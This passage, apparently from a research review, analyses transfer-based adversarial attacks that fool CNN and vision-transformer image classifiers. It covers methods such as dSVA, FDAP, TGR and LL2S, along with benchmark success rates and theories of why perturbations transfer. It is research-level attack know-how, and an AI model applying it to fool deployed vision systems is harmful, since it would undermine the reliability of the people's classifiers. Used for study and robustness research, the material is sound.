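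A separate objection to the larger budget is that people can see the changes. Shaar and colleagues showed eight people one image at a time and asked whether each was original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of the unaltered photographs to be original, but only 11.5% of the P2FA images. The study is small, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the common description of such changes as imperceptible. The result doesn't show that the images were too damaged to recognise, since people can notice grain in a picture of a dog and still recognise the dog.

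The reasons for keeping 16/255 are mostly practical. Most published transfer results use it, so a paper that reports only 4/255 can't be compared with earlier work. At 4/255, most attacks also score so low on a ViT that their ranking could be due to chance. L2T's 41.5% targeted success shows that at least some transfer from CNNs to ViTs at 16/255 is more than general damage to the image. The evidence is weaker for BFA and P2FA, which almost never made ViT-B give the chosen label.

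One could test these two explanations directly by adding each image's perturbation to a different photograph and measuring how often ViT-B mislabels the result. The swapped perturbations would have the same size and texture but would no longer fit the features of the image they were added to. If they fooled ViT-B nearly as often as the originals, general damage would be the likelier explanation.

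## Attacks that use a vision transformer's own internal features

Most of the attacks described so far compute adversarial examples on a CNN. An attacker can just as easily use a vision transformer (ViT) as the surrogate model. Its intermediate features differ from a CNN's, and several recent attacks are designed to use the ViT's features.

### Tokens, queries, keys and values

ViT-B/16, the usual surrogate in this work, has 12 blocks. It represents an image as 196 patch vectors, called tokens, plus a class token that collects information from the others and that the model uses to predict the label. Each block mixes the tokens through attention, then passes each one separately through a small network called an MLP.

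To mix the tokens, the block multiplies each one by three learned matrices, which gives it a query, a key and a value. It then compares every query with every key:

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad Z = AV$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $D$ is the length of a query. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, if a token's query has a score of 2 with one key and 0 with another, the token receives 0.88 times the first value plus 0.12 times the second. The table of weights, $A$, is the attention map. Each block computes several maps in parallel, one per attention head.

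An attack on a ViT's features can aim at a block's output tokens, at the queries, keys or values inside the block, or at the attention map.

### Why methods built for CNNs need changing

Feature-level attacks on CNNs usually disrupt the whole output of one layer. The closest equivalent in a ViT is to disrupt all the tokens leaving a block, which can work badly. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested BIA, an attack that trains a generator to disrupt a middle layer, at a budget of 10/255. With the CNN VGG-19 as the surrogate, BIA fooled Inception-v3 on 66.6% of images and Swin-B on 19.4%. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the rates fell to 31.6% and 8.9%, so a transformer surrogate made the attack worse even against another transformer. CDA, which trains its generator on the classifier's output instead,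 reached 81.8% and 62.1% with the same ViT, so the ViT itself was not the obstacle.

Naseer and colleagues pointed out that attacks on the classification loss use only the last class token and ignore the information about the label in earlier ones. They instead apply a classifier to the class token after every block and attack all these classifiers together. An optional refinement step retrains the tokens first. The method does not suit every transformer, because some have few class tokens or none.

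Methods that alter a CNN's gradients do not always help when the surrogate is a vision transformer. SGM weakens the gradients through a network's residual branches, so that more of the gradient comes through the shortcut connections. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that SGM raised the success rate against ViT-B/16 from 70.9% to 86.0% with the transformer CaiT-S/24 as the surrogate, but lowered it from 28.1% to 18.8% with Visformer as the surrogate.

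### How dSVA works

Wu and colleagues' attack, dSVA, trains a generator, as LTP does, but measures feature disruption in two ViTs trained without labels. DINO was trained to match its outputs for different views of the same image, and MAE was trained to reconstruct hidden patches. The idea is that DINO's features capture overall shape and MAE's capture local texture, so disrupting both should affect more kinds of target model.

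For each of the two ViTs, dSVA minimises the cosine similarity between the features of the original and adversarial images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \cos\left(F_l(x) \odot \gamma S_l,\; F_l(x^{adv}) \odot \gamma S_l\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{adv} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}}$$

Here $F_l$ is one kind of feature at layer $l$, such as the keys. The guide $S_l$ is the class token's attention to each patch, averaged over the heads. Suppose an image has an object patch and a background patch, each with a single feature equal to 1, and the guide weights them 0.9 and 0.3. Without the guide, flipping the sign of either feature lowers the cosine similarity to 0. With it, flipping the object feature lowers the similarity to −0.8, while flipping the background feature lowers it only to 0.8. The generator therefore gains more by disrupting the object.

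The scaling factor $\gamma$, which Wu and colleagues set to 100, should make no difference, because multiplying both vectors by the same number does not change the angle between them. For the same reason, the guide would cancel out if the attack computed a separate similarity for each patch, so it can only matter when the comparison spans several patches.

The generator trains for one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, which takes about seven hours on a single consumer graphics card. After that, it produces each adversarial example in one step.

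### Which features to attack

Wu and colleagues trained separate generators to attack the queries, keys, values or tokens at layer 10, the second-to-last. Keys worked best for DINO and queries for MAE, although the differences were smaller for DINO. Tokens worked worst for both ViTs, by a wider margin for MAE.

They attribute the DINO result to its training, in which one network receives one view of an image as the "query" and a second network receives another view as the "key". But each network computes both queries and keys in every attention layer, so the shared names are weak evidence for this explanation. Their visualisations offer a better clue, because the values and tokens look noisier than the queries and keys, DINO's keys show the clearest object shapes, and MAE's queries show the cleanest texture.

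Attack success generally rose with depth up to layer 10 and fell at layer 11. Attacks on CNNs usually work best at layers nearer the middle, before the layers specialise in scoring classes. DINO and MAE are not trained to score classes, which may be why their deeper layers remain useful for attacks.

Training on DINO and MAE together beat training on either alone by an average of 13.7 percentage points. Training on either one also beat training on an ordinary supervised ViT. The attention guide helped with DINO and with MAE but hurt with the ordinary ViT, whose attention maps were noisier. The guide also sometimes slightly reduced the success of the combined attack.

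### Where the two sets of dSVA results disagree

The table compares the original dSVA results with those in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. It also gives the original paper's results for ATT, a gradient method described below, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate.

| Target model | ATT, original tests (10/255) | dSVA, original tests (10/255) | dSVA, benchmark (16/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 60.4% | 96.8% | 90.3% |
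| ResNet-50 | 40.9% | 81.7% | 68.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.3% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Visformer | 58.8% | 81.4% | 66.1% |
| PiT | 51.1% | 50.5% | 36.5% |
| Swin | 59.1% | 59.8% | 53.1% |
| ViT | not tested | not tested | 56.3% |

Although dSVA gets its features from transformers, it works best on CNNs. In the original tests it doubled ATT's success on ResNet-50 but did no better on PiT and barely better on Swin. The generator is itself a CNN, which may favour patterns that disturb other CNNs. The 56.3% on ViT is weak evidence of transfer between architectures, because DINO and MAE are also ViTs and differ from the target mainly in training.

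The benchmark's rates are lower than the original ones for all six models that both studies tested. They should be higher, because the benchmark uses a larger budget and counts ordinary mistakes as successes. The original rates appear to exclude such mistakes. Every figure for VGG-16, for example, corresponds to a whole number of images out of 869, although the test set contains 1,000. The benchmark's rates may be lower because the two studies used different model weights, or because the benchmark used a generator trained for the smaller budget.

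The same arithmetic gives an error rate on unaltered images, which the benchmark omits. Wu and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Wong, Rice and Kolter, at 16/255, and all their rates for it fit a total of 606 correctly labelled images. This implies that the model mislabels about 39.4% of the unaltered test set, almost the same as the benchmark's 39.7% for I-FGSM. If the benchmark used the same weights, weak attacks have almost no effect on this model. The benchmark's 42.5% for dSVA would then mean that the attack fools the model on only about 5% of the images it originally labelled correctly, compared with 19.6% in the original tests.

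### Making the tokens alike

The averaging in attention tends to make tokens more similar. In deep ViTs they can become nearly identical, a problem known as feature collapse. *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces FDAP, an attack that speeds up this collapse.

They measure the diversity of a layer's tokens by their distance from the average token $\bar z$:

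$$r(z) = \sqrt{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert_2^2}$$

The tokens (1, 3) and (3, 1) have an average of (2, 2) and a diversity of 2. If attention replaces each with 70% of itself and 30% of the other, they become (1.6, 2.4) and (2.4, 1.6), and their diversity falls to 0.8. FDAP searches for a perturbation that lowers the logarithm of this diversity in several blocks at once.

Dispersion reduction, the earlier attack on CNNs, pushes every activation towards the same value, whereas FDAP only pushes the tokens towards one another. For example, two tokens that both equal (1, 3) have zero diversity, even though the activations within each token still differ.

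Gao and colleagues attack blocks 5 to 9 in most ViTs. They reason that earlier features contain too little information and that later ones are too specific to the surrogate. Within each block they attack just before the MLP, because attention has reduced diversity by then and the MLP tends to restore it.

With the large transformer ViT-L/16 as the surrogate, FDAP fooled ResNet-50 on 37.3% of images, barely more than MI-FGSM's 35.0%. On Mixer-B, which mixes patches using MLPs instead of attention, FDAP's rate was 64.6%, compared with 35.1% for MI-FGSM. Because FDAP needs no label, it also works on other tasks. Examples made on a ViT classifier lowered the accuracy score of DETR, a transformer that detects objects, from 44.0 to 15.5.

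### Changing the gradients or the attention

TGR, ATT, FPR and LL2S keep the classification loss and change how the surrogate computes it or its gradient. They use the same internal parts of the ViT as feature-level attacks, but are not strictly feature-level attacks themselves.

TGR, from Zhang and colleagues, is based on the assumption that extreme gradients reflect quirks of the surrogate. In each channel, it removes the largest and smallest token gradients and scales down the rest. In the attention maps, it removes the gradients of whole rows and columns. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, applying TGR only to the attention maps raised average attack success from 56.2% to 67.4% across eight transformers, including the surrogate. Applying it only to the MLPs raised the average to 57.3%, and applying it to every part raised it to 73.6%. On the seven unseen transformers, applying it to every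 part raised the average from 49.9% to 69.8%.

ATT adjusts the gradient scaling for each layer instead of using fixed factors. It also weakens the gradients that pass through attention, and at each step it drops some patches based on the image's content.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FPR, which changes the forward calculation in two ways. It multiplies the weights in selected attention maps by random numbers, which range from −24 to 26 for ViT-B, and applies the softmax again. Ren and colleagues argue that this drives attention weights towards 0 or 1, where the softmax passes back almost no gradient. That can happen to weights that are already large, but an average weight among 197 tokens is about 0.005, and even 26 times that is only 0.13, so a row with evenly spread attention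 stays nearly uniform. FPR also adds each block's earlier token values to the current ones, much as MI-FGSM accumulates gradients. Either change alone raised the attack success rate on CNNs from about 50% to nearly 80%, and together they raised it to 83.8%.

LL2S exploits parts of a ViT that the model can do without. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that randomly dropping up to 40% of attention weights only slightly reduced how often the attack fooled the surrogate, and that moderate dropping improved transfer. LL2S combines dropping attention weights with swapping attention maps between heads, mixing in tokens from the unaltered image, randomly switching off parts of the MLPs, and adding tokens trained to make the surrogate more robust. It learns during the attack which operations to apply in each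 block.

The benchmark gives these success rates at 16/255, with a ViT as the surrogate:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDAP | 40.4% | 66.4% | 58.2% | 49.8% | 42.0% | 46.2% | 51.1% |
| TGR | 57.9% | 80.3% | 76.1% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| FPR | 56.6% | 83.6% | 81.4% | 70.9% | 54.6% | 66.9% | 71.0% |
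| ATT | 61.1% | 79.7% | 76.4% | 63.0% | 68.3% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
| LL2S | 76.8% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 79.1% | 80.6% | 84.1% | 92.7% |

LL2S performs best on every model, and FDAP, the only one of the five attacks with an objective defined on features, performs worst. FPR does worse than TGR on all three transformers in the benchmark, although it beat TGR on every unseen model in its own paper. FPR reached 88.5% on Swin-T and 73.0% on PiT-B in that paper, compared with 71.0% and 54.6% on the benchmark's Swin and PiT. TGR's results differ much less between the two studies. Ren and colleagues tuned FPR's blocks and settings for each surrogate, so the benchmark's settings may suit its ViT less well.

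### Guidance from both families

An attacker can also combine a CNN and a ViT. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced JAD, which trains a diffusion model to generate adversarial examples. During training, a map of important image regions guides the perturbation. The map combines a ViT's attention with VGG-16 gradients that locate the regions behind that network's prediction.

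JAD is meant to find regions that both models rely on, but it combines the maps with a weighted average. With equal weights, a region that scores 1 in one map and 0 in the other gets the same score as one that scores 0.5 in both. Multiplying the maps would single out shared regions more reliably.

JAD's headline rates, 96.3% on ViT-S and 97.2% on DeiT-B, do not measure pure transfer, because the attack may query the target up to 1,000 times and use the answers to choose between candidate images. It usually needs only one query. In Li and colleagues' comparison with transfer attacks, JAD often comes first. But its rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate are all multiples of 1/38, which suggests that they come from only 38 images. Another attack, SIA, has identical results on five target models for two different surrogates, probably because of a copying error.

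### Whether transfer is asymmetric

Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial examples made on ViTs transfer better than those made on CNNs. The benchmark cannot test this directly because it uses different attacks for the two kinds of surrogate, but its best results show the opposite pattern. LL2S examples made on a ViT fool ResNet-50 on 76.8% of images, while OPS examples made on ResNet-50 fool the ViT on 90.6%.

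A fair test would use the same attack in both directions between the same two models. Despite its flaws, the comparison by Li and colleagues allows this for four attacks that average gradients over several versions of the image. DeiT-B has the same basic design as ViT-B but was trained differently, and ViT-S is smaller.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to DeiT-B | DeiT-B to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ViT-S | ViT-S to DenseNet-121 |
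|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 58.6% | 68.9% | 59.3% | 54.9% |
| SIA | 57.9% | 87.8% | 59.4% | 71.8% |
| L2T | 74.4% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 87.3% |
| MuMoDIG | 75.4% | 90.1% | 76.9% | 85.4% |

Transfer from the transformer to the CNN is more successful than the reverse in seven of the eight pairs, by 8 to 30 points. DeiT-B being harder to fool does not fully explain this, because with ViT-B as the surrogate, all four attacks fool DeiT-B slightly more often than DenseNet-121. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, L2T fools DenseNet-121 on 92.6% of images and DeiT-B on only 55.5%. In these tests, adversarial examples made on CNNs transfer much better to other CNNs than to ViTs, while those made on ViTs transfer almost equally well to both.

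Other tests also found a larger gap between transfer to transformers and transfer to CNNs when the surrogate was a ViT. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TGR examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled other transformers on 50% to 86% of images but undefended CNNs on only 38% to 48%. Those CNNs were Inception models and a 152-layer ResNet. Ren and colleagues used mostly smaller CNNs and found roughly equal transfer to the two families. The choice of target models can therefore create or hide much of the gap.

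For a given attack, a ViT is probably the better surrogate when the attacker does not know the target's architecture family. But the size of the advantage is uncertain, and using a stronger attack on a CNN can outweigh it.

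## Why disrupted features carry over to unseen models

A feature-level attack aims at the surrogate's features, but it can only change pixels. The target model computes its own features with its own weights. If it also mislabels the image, it must respond to those pixel changes in a similar way. Researchers have proposed several accounts of this similarity, which reduce to four short arguments:

| Explanation | Premises | Conclusion |
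|---|---|---|
| Shared fragile features | Models trained on similar data learn the same useful patterns. Small pixel changes can alter some of these patterns. | Altering such a pattern misleads every model that relies on it. |
| Aligned gradients | A small step raises a model's loss if it points along the gradient. Different models' gradients point in similar directions. | A step that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. |
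| Overfitting to the last layers | The last layers turn features into scores in a way specific to one network. Attacks on the classification loss exploit these layers. | Attacks on earlier features transfer better. |
| Flat or coarse perturbations | The target's loss surface is roughly a shifted copy of the surrogate's. Broad regions of high loss and smooth patterns survive the shift. | Attacks that seek them transfer better. |

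More than one of these can be true. Two models that share fragile features, for example, should also have partly aligned gradients.

### The same patterns in different coordinates

Two models can give the same output for an image even when their features don't match. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) illustrates this with a model whose score is $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector and $w$ holds the weights. Applying the same rotation $Q$ to both vectors gives a second model with the same scores.

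Suppose the first model has weights (1, 0) and features (3, 1), so its score is 3. The second model's weights and features are the first's rotated by 90 degrees, which makes them (0, 1) and (−1, 3), and its score is also 3. Subtracting 2 from the first feature inside each model lowers the first score to 1 but leaves the second at 3. But a pixel change that moves the first model's features to (1, 1) moves the second's to (−1, 1), so both scores fall to 1.

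The paper found the same contrast in real image classifiers, where noise transferred when it was optimised on the input, but not when it was optimised directly on the representations. This is consistent with feature-level attacks transferring, because they use features to choose a change but make the change in the pixels. For them to transfer, the target must respond to the same patterns in the image, but it doesn't have to store them in the same place.

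### Shared fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that different models learn shared features. It calls a feature non-robust if the feature helps to predict the label but a small perturbation can easily change it. In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that one model would assign them to a different class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained new classifiers on them. The new classifiers labelled many ordinary photographs correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that do help to predict the class.

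If these patterns come from the data, two models should share them even if they have no training images in common. To test this, Inkawhich and colleagues' second paper used two sets of 15 ImageNet categories, with ten category names in common but different images and subcategories. The birds in one set included jays and magpies, while the other had robins and chickadees. Their five-layer attack with the classification loss, run on a ResNet-50 trained on the first set, made a DenseNet-121 trained on the second give the chosen label 63.1% of the time. The rate was 78.5% when both models were trained on the second set, so most of the transfer remained when the training images differed. For a momentum attack on the classification loss alone, the same change reduced the rate from 21.4% to 11.7%.

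Other evidence suggests that ordinary models share fewer features than the argument assumes. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) altered one image until its features in a ResNet-50's second-to-last layer resembled those of a different image. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two images' features in other models. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average similarity was 0.33 in VGG-16 and 0.07 in a ViT. With a ResNet-50 trained to resist very small perturbations, the best averages were 0.53 and 0.21. With the most robust surrogate they tried, the averages fell to 0.33 and 0.09.

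Springer and colleagues conclude that two ordinary networks may share only a few very vulnerable features, while a slightly robust network shares features with all ordinary networks. They suggest that a very robust network ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary ones rely on. The cosines can be compared only within one target model, because the results don't include a baseline for unaltered pairs of images.

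### Aligned gradients

Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients at the same image:

$$S = \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_s \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_t}{\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_s\rVert_2\, \lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_t\rVert_2}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the surrogate's loss and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the target's. Demontis and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial examples transfer better when this similarity is higher and when the surrogate is less complex.

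Even a small similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients can matter, because an image has so many pixel values. Suppose both losses are linear and every gradient entry has the same size, but the signs agree for 51% of the 150,528 values and disagree for 49%, giving a cosine of 0.02. A step along the signs of the surrogate's gradient then raises the target's loss by 2% as much as the surrogate's. If the surrogate's label changes at a step size of 0.2/255, an otherwise similar target's label changes at 10/255, which is within a budget of 16/255 but not 4/255.

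Real loss functions are curved, so the surrogate's gradient also has to stay useful as the image changes. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measures this by the surrogate's smoothness, which is greater when the gradient changes more slowly as the pixels change. The paper adapts an earlier theorem that gives a lower bound on the chance of transfer. For an accurate surrogate and a strong attack, the bound is roughly $C - k\sqrt{1-S}$, where $C$ is larger for a smoother surrogate and $S$ is the lowest similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients over all images. Because $S$ is a worst case, the bound is more useful for identifying which factors affect transfer than for predicting a success rate.

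Adversarial training improves smoothness but reduces similarity. If the loss is at a minimum at the original image, the worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ raises it by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\varepsilon^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature. Training against such perturbations therefore penalises curvature. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a small training budget made the surrogate much smoother and reduced similarity only slightly. At larger budgets, smoothness barely improved while similarity kept falling. As expected from this trade-off, transfer rose and then fell as the budget grew.

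The table gives untargeted PGD success rates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for other ways of training a ResNet-50 surrogate. CutMix pastes pieces of one training image into another, SAM searches for weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss, and JR penalises outputs that change quickly with the input.

| Surrogate's training | VGG-16, 4/255 | VGG-16, 16/255 | MobileNet-v2, 4/255 | MobileNet-v2, 16/255 |
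|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.2% | 61.7% | 7.6% | 49.3% |
| Strong CutMix | 5.5% | 19.3% | 4.2% | 17.0% |
| Adversarial | 14.7% | 96.5% | 15.3% | 97.5% |
| SAM | 22.8% | 91.4% | 12.8% | 81.0% |
| JR | 26.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% | 94.7% |
| SAM and JR | 32.7% | 96.7% | 28.1% | 96.6% |

Every row uses the same attack, but its success on VGG-16 at 16/255 ranges from 19.3% to 96.7%. The data augmentations that gave the most accurate surrogates gave the worst transfer, so higher surrogate accuracy does not necessarily mean better transfer.

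These findings are in some tension with those of Springer and colleagues. Slight robustness reduces gradient similarity in one set of tests but increases the overlap in features in the other. However, gradient similarity describes the first step away from an unaltered image, whereas the feature test uses images after 300 steps of an attack. A smoother surrogate could start in a slightly worse direction and still produce a better adversarial example. Measuring gradient similarity along the whole path would test this.

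*FlyHack* (2026) compares 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system with six CNNs. Gradients were more similar among the fly models (an average cosine of 0.14) than among CNNs of the same size (−0.08). The fly models also had a higher transfer rate than the CNNs (61% against 50%) when every model had the same perturbation limit, but a lower one (15% against 29%) when limits were scaled to how easily each surrogate was fooled. The CNN rates come from only 24 outcomes and the models are not standard image classifiers, but the reversal shows that a link between gradient similarity and transfer can depend on how researchers set the perturbation limit.

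### Disruption layer by layer

The argument about overfitting is easier to check, because it implies that attacks on the classification loss should leave most of the target's layers alone. Inkawhich and colleagues looked inside both models using the auxiliary networks from their attack. They defined disruption at layer $l$ as the rise in the chosen class's estimated probability:

$$p(c_{\text{target}} \mid F_l(x^{adv})) - p(c_{\text{target}} \mid F_l(x))$$

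Unlike $D_l$, the relative length of the shift, this measure counts only movement towards the chosen class. If the probability of that class rises from 0.02 to 0.82, the disruption is 80%.

In the second paper's tests of transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, a momentum attack on the classification loss caused high disruption only in ResNet-50's last few layers and very little anywhere in DenseNet-121. An attack on a well-chosen middle layer caused much more disruption in the middle of both networks. When perturbations were aimed at the earliest layers, their disruption faded with depth. They still often caused errors, so they must have grown as they passed through the network, but without moving toward the chosen class.

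These measurements support the overfitting argument, but the surrogate's last layers still seem to help an attack that also changes the features in earlier layers, at least when both models sort images into the same categories. The middle-layer attack lost much of its disruption near the output. Adding the classification loss restored that disruption in both networks and raised targeted success on DenseNet-121 from 19.4% to 40.3%.

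VGG-19 was a poor surrogate in these tests. With the best layer of each surrogate, the average targeted success rate was 34% for DenseNet-121, 18% for ResNet-50 and only 2.3% for VGG-19. Examples made on VGG-19 never caused more than about 40% disruption in any layer of an unseen model, while those made on the other two reached about 80%.

Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to how well each network separates its classes. They counted the small attack steps needed to make a layer's features look almost certainly like another class, then subtracted the number needed to make them look almost certainly like their own. The difference was much smaller in VGG-19 than in the other networks and generally largest in DenseNet-121. When classes overlap in a layer, pushing features towards one class also partly pushes them towards others, so the target model may not predict the intended label. The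 evidence is only three networks ranked in the same order on two measures, but the explanation fits the untargeted results, where any wrong label counts as success. In the FIA paper's untargeted tests, VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, was the best of the three surrogates.

### Flat regions and coarse patterns

The argument for flatness is geometric. Suppose the surrogate mislabels the image when the perturbation along one direction is between 5/255 and 7/255 or between 10/255 and 16/255. The target has the same two regions, shifted up by 2/255. A perturbation of 6/255, in the middle of the narrow region, then fools only the surrogate, while one of 13/255, in the middle of the broad region, fools both models.

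Attacks designed to find flat regions transfer better in the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, but by very different amounts. RAP raises the loss at the worst point near the current image, and PGN penalises large gradients. Their examples made on ResNet-50 fool VGG-16 at similar rates (87.8% and 88.7%), but fool ViT on 23.8% and 50.1% of images respectively, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM. GRA, which averages gradients over nearby images and corrects for changes in their signs, reaches 46.3% on ViT without an explicit flatness objective, so averaging may account for much of the gain. The benchmark doesn't measure how flat the loss is around the finished images, a measurement that would help separate the effects of averaging and flatness.

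Removing fine detail from the gradient does little by itself to help a perturbation transfer to transformers, as TIM's results show. TIM smooths each gradient with a blurring filter before taking the step, and otherwise works like MI-FGSM. It fools ViT 15.3% of the time, less than one percentage point more often than MI-FGSM, and does worse than MI-FGSM on Swin (19.0% against 28.1%) and PiT (16.5% against 22.5%). Shaar and colleagues' attack produces coarse perturbations by a method other than blurring. TIM's clearest gain is against diffusion purification, where smoothness has a different role.

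### Changing the surrogate and keeping the attack

The experiments on training methods suggest that the surrogate may matter as much as the attack. Springer and colleagues tested this across architectures by running the same targeted attack on ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50. Their robustness parameter is the Euclidean length of the perturbations used in training, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A value of 0.1 is tiny, since changing every pixel value by 16/255 gives a length of about 24. The logit loss raises the chosen class's score directly. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

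| Robustness parameter | Attack's loss | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | Cross-entropy | 9.6% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 0 (ordinary) | Logit | 40.0% | 43.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 59.4% | 50.8% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | Logit | 78.8% | 73.1% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 69.3% | 58.2% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| 1 | Logit | 62.4% | 55.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

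On ViT, switching to the better loss with the ordinary surrogate gains about three percentage points, while switching to the surrogate with a parameter of 1 and keeping cross-entropy gains 29. The attacks all use a budget of 16/255, but they are targeted, so general damage to the image is unlikely to explain the results. The best surrogate parameter is near 0.1 for CNN targets and higher for transformers.

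The July 2026 study of Wang, Zheng and colleagues has the more dramatic untargeted comparison mentioned earlier, in which a change of surrogate raised plain PGD's average success at 16/255 from 6.2% to 78.5%. The rates on each ordinary target model were:

| Surrogate and attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, PGD | surrogate | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
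| Ordinary ResNet-50, BFA | surrogate | 71.4% | 30.6% | 52.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, OPS | surrogate | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-B, PGD | 79.0% | 68.0% | 71.4% | 95.6% |

The two averages cover slightly different targets, and the higher one includes an ordinary Swin-B, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. But the gap is just as clear on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, which differ in architecture from both surrogates. On ViT-B, PGD with the robust surrogate does better than both BFA and OPS with the ordinary one. The features a surrogate learned can therefore matter more than the objective an attacker uses to disrupt them.

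The comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to adversarial training, because the surrogate's architecture also changes. Running PGD on a normally trained Swin-B would control for architecture. Springer and colleagues use ResNet-50 throughout, so their study, though smaller, is better evidence of the effect of adversarial training.

### Same architecture, different training

If architecture determined transfer, two ResNet-50s should fool each other easily. Wang, Zheng and colleagues paired an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one at 4/255:

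| Attack | Ordinary to robust | Robust to ordinary | Robust on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.4% | 5.6% | 32.2% |
| BFA | 1.6% | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| P2FA | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| OPS | 2.2% | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| MEF | 1.2% | 6.4% | 18.6% |

Transfer is weak in both directions, so sharing an architecture is not enough for attacks to transfer well. The two feature-level attacks also do worse than plain PGD when the surrogate is robust, even on the surrogate itself. A robust network's features may be much less exploitable, even with an objective that works well on an ordinary network's features.

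The low transfer rates from robust to ordinary models at 4/255 are consistent with the 78.5% at 16/255, because most attacks at the smaller budget fail even on the source model. PGD fools the robust ResNet-50 on only 161 of 500 images at 4/255, but it fools the robust Swin-B on 92.4% at 16/255. The 5.6% rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 is also higher than the 1.4% to 3.6% at which PGD examples from that model fool the other three ordinary models at 4/255, although the ordinary ResNet-50 may be easier to fool than those models.

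### Sensitivity maps

To compare what classifiers respond to, Wang, Zheng and colleagues reduce each gradient to an adversarial sensitivity map. For every pixel value, the map records +1 if raising it would noticeably increase the loss, −1 if lowering it would, and 0 if neither has much effect. With $G_j$ as the gradient for pixel value $j$ and $\tau$ as a threshold,

$$L_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |G_j| \le \tau \\ \operatorname{sign}(G_j) & \text{if } |G_j| > \tau \end{cases}$$

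They set $\tau$ to $10^{-5}$, take the cosine between two classifiers' maps of the same image, and average it over 100 images. For example, in units of $10^{-5}$, gradients of (4, −3, 0.5, 2, −0.2) and (2, −6, 0.1, −0.4, 5) become the maps (1, −1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0, 1). Each map has three non-zero entries, two of which match in the other map, so their cosine is 2/3.

The average similarity was consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, even with different architectures, and near zero for every pair that included an ordinary one. The robust models' maps concentrated on meaningful parts of the picture, while the ordinary models' maps were noisy. PGD transfer at 4/255, measured as a fraction of white-box success on the target, followed the same pattern. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a perturbation confined to a robust model's few sensitive areas can still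 affect an ordinary model, but much of a perturbation spread over an ordinary model's many sensitive areas has no effect on a robust model. They extend the maps to purifiers with a definition that doesn't need gradients.

They also argue that robust models share so much that a specialised attack adds little. Between robust classifiers at a budget of 4/255, PGD and OPS have almost the same average transfer rate, 5.8% and 5.9%. At 16/255, however, PGD reaches 37.2% and OPS 48.5%, so a specialised attack does help once the budget is large enough for it to work.

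The maps do not explain why the robust Swin-B's PGD examples fool the ordinary models on 78.5% of images at 16/255, since its maps have almost no similarity to theirs. One reason may be that the maps describe only the unaltered image, while the attack moves through many altered versions of it. Another possible reason is that a similarity too small to distinguish from zero can be enough at a large budget, as in the calculation with 51% agreement. The maps are better evidence for why robust models' examples fool other robust models than for why they fool ordinary ones.

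### Whether similar representations predict transfer

A similarity score that predicted transfer would help an attacker choose a surrogate. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose on 20 CNNs. CKA measures how far two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. The networks' average scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, and CKA did not correlate consistently with transfer for any attack. A decision tree did predict success for some types of attack, but its inputs also included the number of layers in each network.

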